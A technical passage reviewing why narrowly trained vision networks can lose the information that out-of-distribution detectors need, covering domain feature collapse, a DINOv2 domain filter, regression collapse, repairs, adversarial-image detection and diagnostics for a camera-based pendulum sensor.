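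Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also find that the best treatment of the features depends on the novelty. They derive how a detector should reshape activations under different assumptions about novel data. Clipping large activations suits noisier novel data, and removing small ones suits novel data with heavier tails. But their own reshaping rule ranked among the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and network they tested. A developer may therefore still find a distance that works fairly well across many kinds of novelty, even though no single distance is best for all of them.

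### Does a single domain leave nothing behind?

A fixed camera only ever sees one kind of scene. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, claim that this makes the loss of information total. They call the kind of image, such as a microscope picture of colon tissue, its domain. Their theorem states that a classifier trained on one domain learns features z with

I(x_d; z) = 0,

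where x_d is the part of the image that identifies its domain. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The image consists of two statistically independent parts, the domain features x_d and the class features x_y, and only x_y determines the class within the training set.
- The features z depend only on the image and retain everything needed to predict the class y.
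- Training minimises I(x; z) − βI(z; y), so it keeps as little information about the image as it can while still predicting the class.

The squares and discs illustrate the argument. If the two shapes are equally common, the outline carries one bit of information. If there are also two equally common colours, colour carries another bit. Features that record only the outline have a loss of 1 − β, and features that record both outline and colour have a loss of 2 − β. Both sets of features predict the class perfectly, so minimising the loss discards the colour. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any information about x_d.

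The third assumption is the weakest. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error and has no explicit term for I(x; z), and Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice. The theorem also describes only variation within the training images, so a feature can satisfy it and still reveal a novelty. For example, suppose a feature is h = a + max(0, c − 2), where c never exceeds 1 in training. On the training images h equals a, so it contains no information about colour, but a new colour with c = 5 raises h by 3.

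For features that lose only part of the information, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any decision can be when the features contain little information. If normal images and images from another domain are equally common and the features contain only 0.1 bits about which is which, any detector gets at least 32% of the decisions wrong. Good detection therefore proves that the features contain the information, but poor detection may only mean that the detector uses it badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the mutual information is zero.

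For a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, a detector that uses the highest class probability has an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight novel sets. Its FPR95 on MNIST digits alone is 38.2%, although the abstract reports 53% on MNIST for models trained on medical images. A Mahalanobis detector on the same network's own features averages 12.5% over the eight sets, so the features retained a lot of information that was not apparent in the output. But it still accepted 27.7% of the handwritten digits as colon tissue, which is a poor result for images that are so obviously different.

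The next table shows the average FPR95 over ten of the paper's eleven datasets, which include satellite images, food and plant leaves. It omits the eleventh, a set of rock photographs, which was an outlier. The novel images came either from classes held out of the same dataset or from other domains. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a broad collection of images.

| Network and detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
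|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, domain filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, domain filter, then Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 11.8% |

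The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper because they use the same network design and the same kind of score, and differ mainly in whether the network was trained on the narrow task. That training made new classes easier to detect, but it raised the share of images from other domains that were missed from 0.9% to 25.4%. The network clearly lost some, though not all, of what was useful for detecting those images.

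### The domain filter

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose first running a filter in a feature space that the narrow training hasn't changed. An unmodified DINOv2 turns the image into a vector, and the filter measures the distance to its 50th nearest training vector. If that distance is above the 99th percentile of the training distances, the filter flags the image as novel. Otherwise, an ordinary detector on the classifier's own features decides.

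On colon tissue, adding the filter to a nearest-neighbour detector lowered the average FPR95 from 13.2% to 0.2% for inputs from other domains, but raised it from 40.0% to 41.5% for new classes of tissue. The filter also separated colon tissue from chest X-rays, although both are medical images.

On food photographs, the same filter gave an FPR95 of 2.3% when combined with the nearest-neighbour detector but 39.1% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector. The second result is strange, because if every image the filter flags stays flagged, adding a detector can only catch more novelties. The two scores may have been combined incorrectly, so a developer should test the combined rule as well as its parts.

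The filter is also sensitive to unusual training images. In the rock dataset, which includes a photograph of a kitchen with a marble countertop, such images raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The filtered nearest-neighbour detector missed 52.5% of the images from other domains. Using the 98th percentile instead reduced the share missed to 27.9% but caused more false alarms. The percentile is calculated from the training images, so a plant would do better to set the threshold with held-out frames.

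The eight novelty sets contained digits, house numbers, textures, X-rays and everyday photographs, but no degraded images from the normal domain. This is the larger gap for a camera in a plant, because the results don't show whether the filter would flag a foggy image of a pendulum.

### How far the results reach a measuring network

These experiments all used classifiers, but separate evidence suggests that networks that output measurements also discard information. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that last-layer features collapse towards a space with only as many dimensions as the network has outputs. This collapse doesn't occur when the network is trained without regularisation, such as weight decay.

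Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in layers before the last. They trained one convolutional network to predict speed and steering angle from simulated driving images and another to predict age from photographs of faces. For a network with t outputs, they measured the share of the features' variance outside the t directions with the most variance. For example, if a two-output network's features have variances of 60, 35, 4 and 1 along their principal components, the share is 5%. The share was small in several layers near the output of both networks.

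The pendulum network outputs the sine and cosine of the angle, so in a fully collapsed layer the features of normal frames would lie on something like a circle, as in the earlier example. If the features of every new frame also stayed in the circle's plane, the detector would add little to what the output already shows. It could flag a prediction such as (0.3, 0.2), which is far from the unit circle, but it would accept the hose at 40 degrees.

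Collapse can also help a detector. The measurements describe normal images, and a novel image may still push the features out of the plane. If normal frames deviate from the plane with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations and easy to detect with a Mahalanobis distance. Detection depends on whether the layers up to that point preserve the deviation. Rangamani and Unal found that the weights of collapsed layers mainly respond to the same few directions as the features do, so the deviation is likely to weaken with each further layer.

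The two papers on classifiers do not apply equally well to a measuring network. The argument about missing evidence carries over directly, because features that don't help predict the angle don't reduce the squared error. The dilution of evidence also carries over, because it comes from the one-class model. The proof of Yang and colleagues needs an adjustment, because it counts the label's information in discrete units and an angle is continuous. One could round the angle to whole degrees. If all angles were equally common, the smallest sufficient features would then contain log₂ 360, or about 8.5, bits per image and no information about fog.

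The theorem implies much less about earlier layers, because they usually haven't yet discarded everything the task doesn't need. As Mondal and colleagues note, a feature can't contain more information about an image than the image itself. Likewise, a layer can't contain more than the one before it. The last convolutional block of the pendulum network comes before its dense layers, so collapse in those layers wouldn't necessarily affect the detector. Pulsipher and colleagues detected fog, splatter and blockages from the block's features, which would be hard to explain if training had removed everything but the angle.

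### Repairs

The easiest fix is to move the detector to an earlier layer, because this doesn't change the sensor network. Detection of blurred pendulum frames rose from 0% to 100% after the move, though the way of summarising the feature maps changed as well. However, a detector at an earlier layer raises more alarms over changes that later layers would have removed.

Distance-preserving training tries to prevent the loss from the start. It constrains the network so that different images can't have nearly the same features. For images x and x′ and positive constants m and M, it aims for

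m‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖.

The left-hand inequality prevents two different images from having identical features. With m = 0.1, two images that are 20 apart have features at least 2 apart. But if the distance between images is the ordinary pixel distance, a thin haze may still change the features less than a small swing of the rod does. Reducing each feature map to one number can also remove the difference. None of the detector comparisons described so far tested this kind of training on a network that outputs a measurement, so its benefit for the pendulum is unknown.

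Self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, trains features for more than the sensor's task. The frozen DINOv2 network's FPR95 of 0.9% on other domains suggests that such features can retain much more information, though the breadth of its training images may matter just as much. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, switching from supervised to self-supervised pretraining had little effect when the detector used the highest class probability as its score. The average FPR95 over three novel sets went from 71.3% to 71.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 73.2% to 70.0% for a small vision transformer. That score uses only the network's output, so the test doesn't show how much more the features retained.

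How a network is trained also affects which novel inputs its features show. Yang and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, including randomly altered copies. A nearest-neighbour detector using this network's features missed 32.9% of images from other domains, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training. Only the ordinary network started from ImageNet weights, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone. The alterations included random colour changes and conversion to grey, which train a network to ignore colour. A developer who wants a detector to notice discoloured frames should leave these alterations out.

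A second detector that works in another feature space can catch many of the novel inputs that a narrowly trained network's features miss. Adding the domain filter to the nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-50 reduced the share of images from other domains that were missed from 25.8% to 2.5%. The second detector does not change the sensor network, but like any separate model, it adds computation and may raise unnecessary alarms.

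### Crafted inputs

Deliberately altered images usually do show in the features. Such an image may look normal to a person, but it has to change the features to change the prediction. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect altered images. It fits models of normal behaviour to each layer of a classifier, using only unaltered images. Some of the models describe the layer's activation values. Others describe how the activations in one layer lead to those in the next, since a small change in one layer can switch on a very different set of units in the next. The detector combines the outputs of all the models.

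Ma and colleagues tested 11 kinds of attack on 13 networks, with images of digits, faces and everyday objects. The detector caught over 90% of the altered images for every attack. Its false-alarm rate was below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet. Even 4% is far too high for a live camera without a stricter threshold or a rule that requires several frames before raising an alarm.

Some of the attacks resemble ordinary camera faults. One changes the brightness of the whole image, another covers part of it with a rectangle, and a third adds small black spots like dirt on a lens. The results are encouraging for use in a plant, but the attacks are chosen to make the classifier fail, and random dirt may affect the features less. Attackers who know how a detector works can often find inputs that evade it.

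### What a tester would see

The most obvious symptom is a detector that misses an easy case, such as a handwritten digit among tissue samples, but catches much subtler changes. The novel images' scores overlap with those of normal images, so no threshold separates them, and changing the one-class model makes little difference.

A tester can find the cause by training an ordinary two-class classifier on the features of normal frames and of frames with a known fault, such as simulated fog, then testing it on new frames. The classifier should be able to draw curved boundaries, for the reason illustrated by the covered lens. It is used only for diagnosis, and the detector itself still learns from normal frames alone.

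| Result on frames with the known fault | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails, but the classifier succeeds on the same vectors | The distance gives the relevant features too little weight | Another one-class model or fewer features |
| The classifier fails on the pooled vectors but succeeds on the full feature maps | Reducing each map to one number removed the evidence | Another summary, or several numbers per map |
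| The classifier fails on the full maps of the monitored layer but succeeds on an earlier layer | The layers in between removed the evidence | A detector on the earlier layer |
| The classifier fails at every layer but succeeds on another network's features | The sensor network barely registers the fault | A second detector in the other network's space |

A classifier can also fail because it has too few labelled frames, especially when its inputs are full feature maps with thousands of values. The tester should therefore check whether its accuracy is still rising as more labelled frames are added.

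Some warning signs appear before data from real faults is available. If two principal components contain nearly all the variance of the pendulum network's monitored layer, the layer has probably collapsed onto the network's two outputs. The tester can also save copies of the network during training and fit a detector to each one. If the angle error keeps falling while the detector misses more simulated faults, further training is probably removing information the detector needs.
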